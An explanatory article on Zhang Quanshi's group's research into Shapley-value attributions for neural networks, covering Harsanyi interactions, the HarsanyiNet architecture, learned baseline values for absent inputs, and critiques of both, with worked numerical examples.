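# Zhang Quanshi's HarsanyiNet and his work on faithful Shapley values for neural networks

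## Shapley values, masked inputs and Harsanyi interactions

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, is a rule from game theory for dividing a reward among the players who jointly earned it. Researchers in explainable AI, the study of how to explain what machine-learning models do, use it to divide a neural network's output among its input variables, such as table columns, image regions or words. Exact shares are hard to compute because the number of network runs required normally doubles with each added variable. Another difficulty is that the method needs a value to replace any variable treated as absent.

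Zhang Quanshi, an associate professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, leads the Lab for Interpretability and Theory-Driven Deep Learning, which presented one paper on each problem at a major conference in 2023. In *HarsanyiNet*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023) built a network that computes its answer and its exact Shapley values in the same run. In *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* (the baseline paper), Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) proposed a test for the replacement values and a way to learn better ones. According to the biography *Quanshi Zhang*, Zhang studied machine intelligence at Peking University, received a doctorate from the University of Tokyo in 2014 and then worked at the University of California, Los Angeles.

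In the tutorial slides *Efforts in Pushing XAI Towards Science*, Zhang (2020) compared the outputs of several popular explanation methods, observed that they conflict, and called many such methods "heuristic technologies, rather than science", a complaint he has made for years. He wanted explanations with a proven theoretical foundation, concepts with strict meanings, accurate attributions, and measures that agree with one another and help engineers design and train networks. In one slide's hypothetical example, a model recommends surgery with a score of 0.9 and attributes parts of that score to individual organs, 0.2 to one and 0.1 to another. The slides list Shapley values under "strict attributions" but leave open how to choose the reference values and how to divide the input into players. The baseline paper addresses the choice of reference values, but whoever runs the analysis still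 has to decide how to divide the input.

Jiqizhixin's Chinese-language column about one of the group's earlier papers has the same programme in its title, *神经网络的可解释性,从经验主义到数学建模* ("The interpretability of neural networks, from empiricism to mathematical modelling"). The ambition had grown by 2025, when Zhou, Ren and colleagues, including Zhang, asked in the essay *Towards the first principles of explaining DNNs* whether the interactions described below could serve as a first-principles explanation of deep networks. They conceded that the question is open.

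### The Shapley value

Let $N=\{1,\dots,n\}$ be the set of players and $V(S)$ the reward that a set $S$ of them would earn without the others, with $V(\emptyset)=0$. Suppose the players join one at a time. When player $i$ arrives and finds the set $S$ already there, the reward changes by $V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)$. The Shapley value of $i$ is the average of this change over all $n!$ orders of arrival:

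$$\phi(i)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. There are $|S|!$ ways to order those members and $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways to order the players after $i$.

Four axioms single this rule out:

- Linearity: if a game's reward is the sum of the rewards of two other games, each player's value is the sum of its values in those two.
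- Dummy: a player who adds the same amount to every set receives exactly that amount, and so nothing if it adds nothing.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every set that contains neither of them receive the same value.
- Efficiency: the values add up to the whole reward $V(N)$.

No other rule satisfies all four, a result that Chen and colleagues credit to Young (1985), and this is the main reason people trust Shapley values more than other attribution methods. But the theorem takes $V$ as given, so it does not establish whether a particular $V$ describes a network well. Much of the criticism concerns this question or related ones. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the use of Shapley values in explainable AI a prime example of "provable lack of rigor" that can mislead decision-makers. João Marques-Silva makes the same case in the slides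 of *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), but he wants to correct the values and keep them. In the survey *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Deng, Pei and colleagues, including Zhang, consider it unresolved whether any attribution method reflects the real contributions of the inputs, and which one does.

### A network as a game

To turn a network into a game, let $v(\mathbf{x})$ be a single number that the network outputs for the input $\mathbf{x}=(x_1,\dots,x_n)$. For a classifier this is usually the score of the correct class. Each variable also has a baseline value $b_i$, which represents its absence; which baseline values are right is in dispute. The masked sample $\mathbf{x}_S$ keeps $x_i$ for every variable in $S$ and puts $b_i$ everywhere else. The reward for $S$ is then

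$$V(S)=v(\mathbf{x}_S)-v(\mathbf{x}_\emptyset),$$

the output on the masked sample minus the output with everything masked. By the efficiency axiom the Shapley values add up to $v(\mathbf{x})-v(\mathbf{x}_\emptyset)$. So they never divide the raw output. They divide its distance from what the network returns for a fully masked input, and if the baseline values change, the quantity under division changes too.

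Computing exact Shapley values from the formula takes $2^n$ runs of the network. For one variable $i$, the sum pairs each of the $2^{n-1}$ sets without $i$ with the same set plus $i$, so it uses every subset of $N$. Each subset needs its own run because the output on one masked sample does not, in general, determine the output on another. The other variables reuse the same runs, so the total for all of them is still $2^n$. The Census Income data, a standard table for predicting income, has $n=12$ and needs 4,096 runs per person, which is feasible. At $n=16$, the largest size for which Chen and colleagues computed true values this way, the number is 65,536. An image cut into a 16-by-16 grid has 256 variables and would need about $10^{77}$ runs.

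The usual alternative to computing Shapley values exactly is to estimate them by sampling. This means adding the variables in random orders, recording how much each one changes the output, and averaging the changes for each variable. Each order takes $n+1$ runs of the network and yields one observation per variable. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so a tenfold gain in accuracy takes a hundred times as many runs. Chen and colleagues found that such methods usually needed thousands of runs to get relatively accurate values. Sampling therefore has little advantage for a 12-column table, where 4,096 runs give the exact values, but it is useful when $n$ is larger. Faster methods exist, some of which train a second network to predict the values, but they are less accurate.

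### Harsanyi interactions

Both of the group's papers come at the problem through a different quantity, which the game theorist John Harsanyi introduced in 1963. A network rarely uses its inputs one by one. An eye, a nose and a mouth may each do little for a face detector's score, and a good deal when all three appear together. The Harsanyi interaction $I(S)$ isolates the part of the output that appears only when every variable in $S$ is present. Its recursive definition takes the reward for $S$ and subtracts everything that smaller sets already account for:

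$$I(S)=V(S)-\sum_{L\subsetneq S}I(L),\qquad I(\emptyset)=0$$

For a single variable this gives $I(\{a\})=V(\{a\})$. For a pair it gives $V(\{a,b\})-V(\{a\})-V(\{b\})$, what the two achieve together beyond what they achieve apart. Unrolling the recursion produces an alternating sum over all subsets:

$$I(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,V(T)$$

The baseline paper calls these interactions "causal patterns" and uses the raw output $v(\mathbf{x}_T)$ in the sum where HarsanyiNet uses $V(T)$. The two versions agree for any non-empty $S$, because the constant $v(\mathbf{x}_\emptyset)$ is added as often as it is subtracted.

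Adding up the interactions recovers the network's output on every masked sample: $v(\mathbf{x}_S)=v(\mathbf{x}_\emptyset)+\sum_{T\subseteq S}I(T)$. This identity holds for any function, even a table of random numbers, because it only rewrites $2^n$ outputs as $2^n$ other numbers. That makes it a weaker result than the group's papers suggest when they present it as a proof that interactions explain a network faithfully. Whether the interactions help anyone understand the network depends on how many of them matter.

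The link to Shapley values is short. A variable's Shapley value is the sum of all interactions that contain it, each divided by the size of its set:

$$\phi(i)=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{I(S)}{|S|}$$

This follows from the random order in which the players arrive. The effect $I(S)$ enters the output when the last member of $S$ arrives, so it counts towards that member's contribution. Every member of $S$ is equally likely to be last, so each receives $I(S)/|S|$ on average.

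Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that predicts income from age, education, occupation and marital status and has only four non-zero interactions. They leave the effects as symbols. With invented numbers, the division looks like this:

| Interaction | Effect | Age | Education | Occupation | Marital status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| age, occupation | 1.2 | 0.6 | | 0.6 | |
| age, education | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | | |
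| age, occupation, marital status | −0.6 | −0.2 | | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| occupation, marital status | 0.4 | | | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Sum | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

The Shapley values in the bottom row add up to 1.8, the model's output minus its output with all four variables masked. The third interaction shows how the recursion works. With age, occupation and marital status present and education masked, the reward is $1.2+0.4-0.6=1.0$. Subtracting the two pairs' effects, 1.2 and 0.4, from that reward gives the third interaction's effect, −0.6. A negative effect like this arises when variables overlap, so that the three together contribute less than the pairs would suggest.

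Marital status has a Shapley value of exactly zero, although the model uses it in two interactions. It raises the score by 0.4 when occupation is present without age and lowers it by 0.2 when both are present, and these effects cancel when averaged over all orders of adding the variables. A zero can therefore mean that the network ignores a variable or that its effects balance out. Readers can distinguish these cases from the list of interactions but not from the Shapley values, which is one reason Zhang's group treats interactions as more basic.

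For an ordinary network, computing Shapley values from Harsanyi interactions takes just as many network runs, since the alternating sum for the largest set still needs all $2^n$ masked outputs. HarsanyiNet avoids those runs because its neurons compute the interactions directly.

### How many interactions matter

Both papers rely on an empirical claim that the group calls sparsity, which is that only a few of the $2^n$ possible interactions have effects well above zero. HarsanyiNet can represent no more interactions than it has internal units, so it suits only tasks that need few interactions. The baseline paper treats a small number of strong interactions as a sign of good baseline values, and reports that one input usually has fewer than 100. Chen and colleagues also found few strong interactions when they computed all the interactions for several standard networks on tabular data and handwritten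 digits.

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, tried to prove that sparse interactions emerge. They count an interaction as salient if its strength exceeds 5% of the strongest one on the same input, so one very strong interaction can push many moderate ones below the threshold. Their proof needs three conditions. Here $\bar u^{(k)}$ denotes the average reward over all sets of $k$ variables.

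1. No interaction involves more than $M$ variables, where $M<n$.
2. The average reward $\bar u^{(k)}$ never falls as $k$ grows, so on average the network becomes more confident as it sees more.
3. Confidence does not collapse under masking. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) gives this as $\bar u^{(k')}\ge (k'/k)^p\,\bar u^{(k)}$ for $k'\le k$ and some constant $p>0$. With $p=2$, for example, half of the variables must keep at least a quarter of the reward.

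Ren and colleagues argue that sparsity comes from the task, not the architecture. If so, some tasks should break it. One example is a function that returns 1 when an odd number of variables is present and 0 otherwise. Its average reward jumps between 0 and 1 as $k$ grows, which violates the second condition, and its interaction on every non-empty set is $(-2)^{|S|-1}$, so none is zero. Checking a checksum is a task of this kind, unlike recognising a partly hidden dog.

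The newest evidence is broader, and the researchers have changed what they count. In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) tested image classifiers, a network for 3D point clouds and language models of up to 14 billion parameters. The average number of salient interactions per input ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across models, out of 2,048 possible ones for images and text. The 100 strongest reproduced the outputs on all masked samples with an $R^2$ of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) reports a similar figure, typically no more than about 50 per input. The newer theory also replaces the three conditions with two: the average output must rise as more variables appear, and it must rise smoothly.

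These counts do not carry over directly to the 2023 papers. Zhang and colleagues now use two kinds of interaction, the AND kind defined above and an OR kind, which takes effect when at least one variable in its set is present. Ten variables therefore give 2,048 adjustable effects but only 1,024 masked outputs. Many combinations of effects fit those outputs equally well, so the researchers pick one with an objective that rewards sparsity. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024), an earlier paper from the group, found the revised interactions sparser than the original Harsanyi ones. The difference can be large because a single OR over $k$ variables becomes $2^k-1$ interactions when rewritten in AND terms. A network with few interactions in the new description could therefore have many in the one that HarsanyiNet and the baseline paper use.

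The evidence is also limited to small numbers of variables. The 2026 tests cut each input into nine or ten, because a full count needs all $2^n$ runs for $n$ variables, and nobody can check sparsity this way for the hundreds of variables in a finely divided image. Most of the measurements also come from Zhang's group, which by 2023 had published more than fifteen papers on such interactions in three years. BAIR Blog's *识别LLM中的交互* offers some outside support. It describes SPEX, an algorithm that searches for interactions among very large numbers of inputs to a language model and also relies on the assumption that the important ones are few and involve few variables each.

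## What it means for an input to be absent

A player can leave a game, but a neural network needs a value for every input. Anyone computing Shapley values must therefore choose a number to stand for "absent", and that number affects every masked sample and every interaction computed from those samples. In the baseline paper, Ren and colleagues observe that nobody had a theory for checking whether such a number removes all the signal a variable carries. They propose checking this by counting interactions.

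### The usual substitutes

Before the baseline paper, researchers mostly used five kinds of replacement for absent inputs. Zero, mean and blurred replacements use a single value for each absent input. Marginal and conditional replacements use many values and average the network's outputs.

| Replacement | What goes in the gap | Fault that the baseline paper reports |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The number 0 | Adds signals of its own, such as black patches in an image |
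| Mean | The variable's average over the data | Adds grey patches, whose edges can form new interactions |
| Blur | A smoothed copy of the same image | Removes fine detail but leaves coarse shapes |
| Marginal distribution | Values from other samples, whatever the present variables are | Gives a variable a share even where its term in a known formula is zero |
| Conditional distribution | Values that are likely given the present variables | Beats some of the others, but still leaves or creates many interactions |

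Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), among others, made the point about blurring earlier, in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*. Image masks can also reveal what they hide, because blacking out a cat leaves its shape visible. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian, 2023) presents a masking method that avoids this problem.

Zero is the standard baseline, but *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) points out that a yes-or-no variable whose value is 0 then always gets a zero share, because it already equals its baseline. If a bank approves a loan because the applicant has no previous defaults, the "previous default" column gets no credit.

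The coding of the data also matters, as *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) illustrates with a linear model that includes gender. If the table codes men as 1 and the model adds 5 points for them, a man's gender has a share of 5 against a zero baseline. If the table instead codes women as 1, and the model is adjusted so that every prediction stays the same, his gender has a share of 0. A mean baseline gives the same share under both codings.

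### The case for conditional distributions

Most of these replacements also produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. If some pixels come from a handwritten 3 and the rest from other images, the result is usually not a digit. The network was never trained on what to output for such inputs, yet the Shapley formula gives those outputs full weight. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue that explanations based on such inputs are often incorrect. They prefer to draw the missing values from their distribution given the values that are present, so that every masked sample looks like real data. Because that distribution is hard to learn, they propose training either a generative model to fill in the missing values or a model to predict the reward for each set directly.

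They also worry about hidden discrimination. For example, a lending model might use an applicant's postcode and ignore ethnicity in a town where each determines the other. With marginal replacement, ethnicity has a Shapley value of zero. With conditional replacement, either variable provides the same information as both, so each receives half of the credit. An auditor looking for indirect discrimination would want the conditional answer, but an engineer who wants to know which columns the network reads would find it misleading. Other researchers have raised roughly this objection to conditional replacement. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the two answers can differ by an arbitrary factor when variables are perfectly correlated.

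Taufiq and colleagues (2023) object in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* that ordinary replacement depends on how the model behaves outside the data, while conditional replacement depends too much on how the data are distributed. Their alternative, ManifoldShap, evaluates the model only on realistic inputs.

A plausible replacement for a word can also add information when it should only remove some. Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, examined a language model that classified the film review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. One masked version, "plot is fun but brief", had a negative score of 0.03, and replacing "plot" with "practice" raised the score to 0.51. This comparison suggests that "plot" pushes strongly towards a positive verdict, but Lu's reference ranking puts it second among the words that push towards a negative one. That ranking is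 itself a judgement, since it came from testing rankings that language researchers had suggested.

Lu concludes that a replacement should be uninformative about the output, meaning that $p(y\mid x_i')=p(y)$, where $y$ is the predicted label and $x_i'$ is the replacement. Since $p(y)$ is hard to estimate, Lu's method reweights sampled replacements according to the model's uncertainty. Lu acknowledges that the condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a word that is uninformative alone can be informative when combined with other words.

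### Zhang's criterion

Zhang's group also wants absence to mean no information, but judges it by the interactions inside the network's output. The argument runs as follows:

1. The output on any masked sample is a sum of interactions, and only a few of them are strong.
2. Removing a variable should remove every interaction that contains it and create no new ones.
3. A wrong baseline value splits one interaction among many variables into several, most of them among fewer variables.
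4. The right baseline values are therefore the ones that leave the fewest strong interactions.

The claim that a few interactions suffice rests on the group's own earlier work, including *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2023). To support the link between interactions and information, the baseline paper compares a normal image with white noise. The average interaction strength was 5.53 on the image and 0.23 on the noise.

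Any baseline value satisfies half of the requirement about removal. An appendix proves that masking a variable sets every interaction containing it to zero, and the proof uses only the fact that the masked variable equals its baseline, which could be zero, the mean or a million. So only the other half of the requirement, the ban on creating new interactions, can distinguish good baselines from bad ones.

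The theorem about splitting concerns functions with a single interaction,

$$f(\mathbf{x})=w\prod_{j\in S}(x_j-\delta_j),$$

where $w$ is a constant. The output is zero as soon as any variable $x_j$ equals its $\delta_j$, so the paper takes the $\delta_j$ as the correct baseline values. With other values $b_j$, write each factor as $(x_j-b_j)+(b_j-\delta_j)$ and multiply out. Each term of the expansion is one interaction:

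$$I(T)=w\prod_{j\in T}(x_j-b_j)\prod_{j\in S\setminus T}(b_j-\delta_j),\qquad T\subseteq S$$

If $b_j$ is correct, the factor $b_j-\delta_j$ is zero, and every interaction that leaves out variable $j$ vanishes. The remaining interactions can leave out only wrongly set variables, so $m'$ wrong values produce at most $2^{m'}$ interactions. With five variables and two wrong values, for example, there are four interactions, one among three variables, two among four and one among all five. Interactions of a single variable appear only when at least four of the five values are wrong.

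The paper's smallest example is $f=w(x_p-2)(x_q-3)$ at the input $(3,4)$, where the output is $w$. The correct baseline values are 2 and 3.

| | Baselines (2, 3) | Baselines (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output with both masked | $0$ | $2w$ |
| Interaction of $p$ alone | $0$ | $-4w$ |
| Interaction of $q$ alone | $0$ | $-3w$ |
| Interaction of $p$ and $q$ | $w$ | $6w$ |
| Shapley value of $p$ | $0.5w$ | $-w$ |
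| Shapley value of $q$ | $0.5w$ | $0$ |

The paper uses the raw output, so the $2w$ counts as the interaction of the empty set, which makes four interactions. The wrong baselines reverse the sign of $p$'s share and make $q$ look irrelevant, although the two variables play the same role in the function.

The general criterion picks the baseline values $\mathbf{b}$ that minimise the total number of strong interactions over the whole dataset:

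$$\mathbf{b}^*=\arg\min_{\mathbf{b}}\sum_{\mathbf{x}}\bigl|\{S\subseteq N:\ |I(S\mid\mathbf{x},\mathbf{b})|>\tau\}\bigr|$$

Here $\tau$ is the threshold for a strong interaction. The theorem does not prove that this works for a trained network, whose output is never a single product. For that case, Zhang's group appeals to Occam's razor and suggests that the simplest account "may potentially represent the essence" of how the network reaches its output.

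### Learning the baseline values

Minimising that count directly is infeasible for an image, because each candidate set of baselines would require all $2^n$ network runs again for every sample. The count also changes in jumps, so gradient descent, the standard way of training networks, has no direction in which to improve it.

The paper therefore penalises the low-order interactions that wrong baselines tend to create. It does so through a quantity that is cheap to estimate, the Shapley value of order $m$:

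$$\phi_i^{(m)}=\mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{|S|=m}\bigl[v(\mathbf{x}_{S\cup\{i\}})-v(\mathbf{x}_S)\bigr]=\mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{|S|=m}\Bigl[\sum_{L\subseteq S}I(L\cup\{i\})\Bigr]$$

$\phi_i^{(m)}$ is variable $i$'s average contribution when added to a set $S$ of exactly $m$ other variables. Averaging it over all $m$ from 0 to $n-1$ gives the ordinary Shapley value. An interaction among $k$ variables can contribute only when $m$ is at least $k-1$, so contributions at small $m$ include only interactions among a few variables. One version of the loss sums $|\phi_i^{(m)}|$ over samples, variables and values of $m$ up to a limit $\lambda$. The other takes the absolute value of each individual contribution, or marginal benefit, before averaging, so that a gain in one context cannot cancel a loss in another.

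In the two-variable example, take $m=0$. With baselines (1, 1), the contributions are $-4w$ and $-3w$, so the loss is $7|w|$. With baselines (2, 3), both contributions are zero and stay zero for any other input, so gradient descent is likely to move the baselines there.

The researchers set $\lambda$ to half the number of variables for tables and a fifth for images. "Low-order" is therefore a loose term, since for a 12-column table it includes interactions among up to seven columns. They estimated each term from 100 random contexts, and for images they worked on 100 randomly chosen pixels at a time. On one graphics card, learning took about an hour for the Census Income table and three hours and 44 minutes for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The baselines are learned once per network because all inputs share them. Learning them does not speed up the calculation of Shapley values,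 which the researchers still estimated by sampling. The learned baselines scored best in their tests.

### Does the criterion find absence?

The values computed against (1, 1) in the example are arithmetically correct. The output falls from $2w$ at (1, 1) to $w$ at (3, 4), and the Shapley values assign that fall to $p$. They measure the change from a different baseline than the values computed against (2, 3). The paper tends to treat such values as mistakes. One of its test functions contains the term $-4.52x_8$, and the input has $x_8=0$. A mean baseline gives $x_8$ a share of 2.26, which the paper calls incorrect because the term is zero. But the baseline value of $x_8$ is 0.5, and changing it from 0.5 to 0 does raise the output by 2.26.

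*Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats baseline dependence as a fault only if researchers hide their baseline or present the result as the one true attribution. The baseline paper claims to have found the true absence state, so its argument depends on the criterion identifying values that actually represent absence.

In some simple cases, the baseline that produces the fewest Harsanyi interactions does not represent absence in the ordinary sense. Suppose an alarm rings if at least one of three detectors, for smoke, heat and gas, is triggered. With "not triggered" as the baseline for each detector, this rule produces seven interactions when all three go off. With "triggered" as the baseline, it produces at most one, and the training loss at $m=0$ falls to zero. The method would thus represent an absent detector by one that has gone off. When smoke alone sets off the alarm, all three Shapley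 values are then zero, because the alarm also rings in the fully masked state. The paper accepts this consequence. One of its synthetic functions contains a smooth version of this rule, $\text{sigmoid}(3x_6+3x_7+3x_8-1.5)$, and the paper lists 1 as the correct baseline for all three variables. An appendix explains that the paper treats the rarer state of a pattern as the active one, and all three variables are zero in only one of the eight combinations.

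That is consistent, but few people who ask why an alarm rang would accept it. The answer also depends on which interactions one counts. The group's newer work allows OR interactions, and a single one of these describes the alarm under the ordinary baseline of "not triggered" too. A description that is simple in terms of the chosen interactions may not be simple in the terms the network uses.

The paper discusses a related case, $3.2x_1x_2+1.5x_3(x_4-1)$. It acknowledges that multiplying out the bracket gives three patterns instead of two, but chooses the two-pattern reading by Occam's razor. Both readings describe the function exactly, but they give different attributions. At the input (1, 1, 1, 0), the two-pattern reading gives $x_3$ and $x_4$ a share of −0.75 each, while the three-pattern reading, with a baseline of 0 for $x_4$, gives $x_3$ the whole −1.5.

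The method also depends on summing the loss over many samples. For a single input, the easiest way to eliminate interactions is to set the baseline equal to the input, which leaves only the constant output. In the two-variable example, baselines of (3, 4) and (2, 3) both bring the loss at $m=0$ to zero. Adding a sample at (5, 6) distinguishes them, because (3, 4) then incurs a loss of $4|w|$. This works well with varied data. But whenever a variable equals its baseline, its own terms in the loss vanish, so the method favors values that many samples share, regardless of how the network uses them. For example, the corner pixels of handwritten digits are black in nearly every image, so a black baseline removes their terms from the loss for nearly every sample.

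The criterion cannot determine the baseline of a variable that acts alone. A term such as $2.24x_4$ produces one interaction under almost any baseline, and only the size of that interaction changes. Minimizing the training loss would set the baseline to the median of $x_4$ in the data. Yet one of the paper's test functions contains $2.24(x_4-0.68)$, and the paper uses 0.68 as the correct baseline, which gives $x_4=1$ a share of 0.72. Moving the constant out of the bracket leaves the function unchanged but makes the "correct" baseline 0 and the share 2.24. For another set of test functions, the authors excluded variables that act alone and those whose interactions required conflicting baselines, which left 61 of 92 variables with a known answer.

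Conflicting baselines are the more serious problem for real networks, which presumably use most variables in several ways. An appendix gives an example in which a variable $a$ enters two separate products, as the factor $a-0.5$ in one and as $a+0.5$ in the other. The values 0.5 and −0.5 are equally good baselines for $a$, because each keeps one product whole and splits the other. The authors use this example to explain why a few learned values depended on the starting point. The example also means that sometimes no single number can represent absence as they define it.

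The name "causal patterns" can be misleading, because the patterns describe only how a model's output responds when someone masks its inputs. If a model predicts income from education and occupation, a strong pattern between the two is no evidence that more education would raise anyone's pay.

### More recent advice

Work from 2026 mostly gives up the search for one correct baseline. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of Shapley methods for high-stakes decisions, notes that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point and that each definition of absence carries its own assumptions about the data and the purpose of the explanation. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains networks that solve physical equations, recommends choosing the baseline case by case and reporting it with every result. Zero may be physically inadmissible for a density or a permeability, so the paper advises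 using a mean in such cases. It also compared zero and mean baselines on two problems and found no meaningful difference in faithfulness scores. However, it scored each baseline against that baseline's own reference values, so the comparison could hardly have shown which was better.

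## How HarsanyiNet computes exact Shapley values in one pass

HarsanyiNet takes the baseline values as given, and Chen and colleagues set them to zero for every input variable. They avoid the $2^n$ runs by restricting what the network can compute. Each internal neuron, which they call a Harsanyi unit, depends on one fixed set of input variables and is active only if all of them are present.

### What a Harsanyi unit must do

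Let $z_u(\mathbf{x})$ be the output of unit $u$, and let its receptive field $R_u$ be the set of input variables that can affect it. The unit has to meet two requirements:

1. Only the variables in $R_u$ affect the unit. If two inputs agree on those variables, the unit's output is the same for both.
2. Masking any variable in $R_u$ sets the unit's output to zero.

Together, these requirements determine the unit's output on every masked sample. The output is $z_u(\mathbf{x})$ if $S$ contains all of $R_u$, and zero otherwise. Ordinary neurons don't meet the masking requirement, because hiding one of their inputs usually changes their output without making it zero.

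Each unit therefore has exactly one interaction in the game whose reward is that unit's output. This follows from the recursive definition of $I(S)$. If $S$ lacks some member of $R_u$, the output is zero for $S$ and all its subsets, so the interaction is also zero. At $S=R_u$, the output is $z_u(\mathbf{x})$ and there is nothing to subtract, so the interaction is $z_u(\mathbf{x})$. Any larger set containing $R_u$ gives the same output, but subtracting the interaction of $R_u$ leaves zero.

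The network's output is a weighted sum of all its units, $v(\mathbf{x})=\sum_u w_u z_u(\mathbf{x})$. Interactions add up with the same weights, because their definition only adds and subtracts outputs. Unit $u$ therefore contributes $w_u z_u(\mathbf{x})$ to the interaction of $R_u$, and the members of $R_u$ share that amount equally:

$$\phi(i)=\sum_{u:\,i\in R_u}\frac{w_u\,z_u(\mathbf{x})}{|R_u|}$$

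One ordinary run of the network produces every term on the right-hand side. Computing the Shapley values then takes at most one addition for each pair of input variable and unit, or at most 3,600 additions for a network with 12 inputs and 300 units. The same run also gives Shapley values for every class, since the classes use the same units with different weights.

All units are zero when every variable is masked, so $v(\mathbf{x}_\emptyset)=0$ and the Shapley values add up to the output. The weighted sum of the units has to be the last step. A classifier normally converts its scores into probabilities with a non-linear function, which would mix the units and create new interactions. The Shapley values therefore divide a class's score, not its probability, among the input variables.

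### Inside a block

Chen and colleagues build the network from a stack of blocks. A unit in any block works as follows:

1. It takes inputs from a chosen set of neurons in earlier blocks, its children. In the first block the children are input variables, each measured as its distance from the baseline, $x_i-b_i$.
2. A linear operation forms a weighted sum of the children's outputs.
3. An AND operation passes that sum on if every child is non-zero, and otherwise replaces it with zero.
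4. A ReLU, the standard function that turns negative numbers into zero, gives the unit's output.

The unit's receptive field is the union of its children's receptive fields. It depends only on the connections, so it is the same for every input after training.

This construction satisfies the masking requirement. Masking variable $i$ makes $x_i-b_i$ zero, so the AND operation zeroes every first-block unit that has $i$ as a child. This zeroes those units' parents in the second block, and so on through the later blocks. A variable belongs to a unit's receptive field only if such a chain connects them, so masking any variable in the field zeroes the unit.

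Skip connections bypass the later blocks and carry every unit's output directly to the final sum. Without them, the early units would affect the output only through the non-linear operations of later blocks, and the formula for $\phi(i)$ would have no weights for those units. The weights $w_u$ can be negative, so the network can represent negative interactions even though the units' outputs are never negative.

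In principle a unit may have children in any earlier block, but in the versions that Chen and colleagues tested, it takes them only from the block immediately before. Receptive fields can grow quickly. If each first-block unit covered two of 12 columns at random, a second-block unit with ten random children would cover about ten columns on average. A later unit can represent a small set only if training leaves it with few children or with children whose receptive fields overlap.

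### Training the choice of children

Chen and colleagues determine whether one neuron is another's child by attaching a trainable number $\tau$ to each possible connection and using the connection when $\tau>0$. The connection switches abruptly between unused and used at $\tau=0$, so gradient descent again has no useful gradient for adjusting $\tau$.

They get round this with a straight-through estimator, a standard trick that uses the hard choice when the network computes its output but substitutes a smooth slope when it computes gradients. Here the substitute is

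$$\beta\,\frac{e^{-\tau}}{(1+e^{-\tau})^2},$$

the slope of an S-shaped curve multiplied by a constant $\beta$. It is steepest at $\tau=0$, so connections close to the threshold are the easiest to switch. In the tabular model each unit starts with ten randomly chosen children at $\tau=1$ and the other candidates at $-1$. In the image model $\tau$ starts at small random values around zero, which selects about half of the candidates.

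The AND operation causes a similar difficulty, since a gate that is either open or shut gives no hint about how to open it. Chen and colleagues replace it with a smooth version. If $C_u$ is the set of children and $g_u$ their weighted sum, the unit passes on

$$h_u=g_u\Bigl[\prod_{c\in C_u}\tanh(\gamma z_c)\Bigr]^{1/|C_u|}$$

The function $\tanh$ is zero at zero and approaches 1 for large inputs. The root keeps the product from shrinking just because a unit has many children. With ten factors of 0.9, the plain product is 0.35, but its tenth root is 0.9. The constant $\gamma$ sets how quickly each factor rises with the child's output. At $\gamma=100$, the setting used for tabular data, an output of 0.02 gives a factor of 0.96. At $\gamma=1$, which the main image model uses, the output has to reach about 2 to give the same factor.

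The approximation that Chen and colleagues describe affects only the gate, and the Shapley values of the resulting network are still exact because the gate meets both requirements. If any child is zero, its factor is exactly zero and so is the product. If all the variables in the receptive field are present, the other variables do not affect the gate's value. The formula assumes that no child is negative, because the root of a negative product may not be a real number. ReLU ensures this from the second block on, but in the first block the inputs themselves must not fall below the baseline.

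### A worked example

An example network has three inputs, $\mathbf{x}=(2,1,3)$, each with baseline 0. It has three units and uses the plain AND operation. Units $a$ and $b$ are in the first block, and $c$ is in the second.

| Unit | Value | Receptive field | Output weight | Contribution | Share per variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a=x_1$ | 2 | $\{1\}$ | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| $b=x_2+x_3$ | 4 | $\{2,3\}$ | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
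| $c=0.5a+0.5b$ | 3 | $\{1,2,3\}$ | 2 | 6 | 2 |

The output is $2+2+6=10$. Variable 1 receives 2 from $a$ and 2 from $c$, so its Shapley value is 4. Variables 2 and 3 each receive 1 from $b$ and 2 from $c$, so each has a Shapley value of 3. The three values add up to the output, 10.

The original formula gives the same answer for variable 2. The table lists the sets it can join.

| Already present | Weight | Output before | Output after | Change |
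|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1/6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| $x_3$ | 1/6 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| $x_1$ and $x_3$ | 1/3 | 2 | 10 | 8 |

The weighted sum is $2/6+8/3=3$.

Variable 3 supplies three quarters of $b$, but its Shapley value is no larger than variable 2's because removing either variable sets both $b$ and $c$ to zero. Without the AND operations but with the same weights, the network would compute $2x_1+1.5x_2+1.5x_3$, which equals the HarsanyiNet's output whenever all three inputs are positive. Its Shapley values at $(2,1,3)$ would instead be 4, 1.5 and 4.5, because Shapley values also depend on the outputs when variables are missing, and the two networks can differ in those cases.

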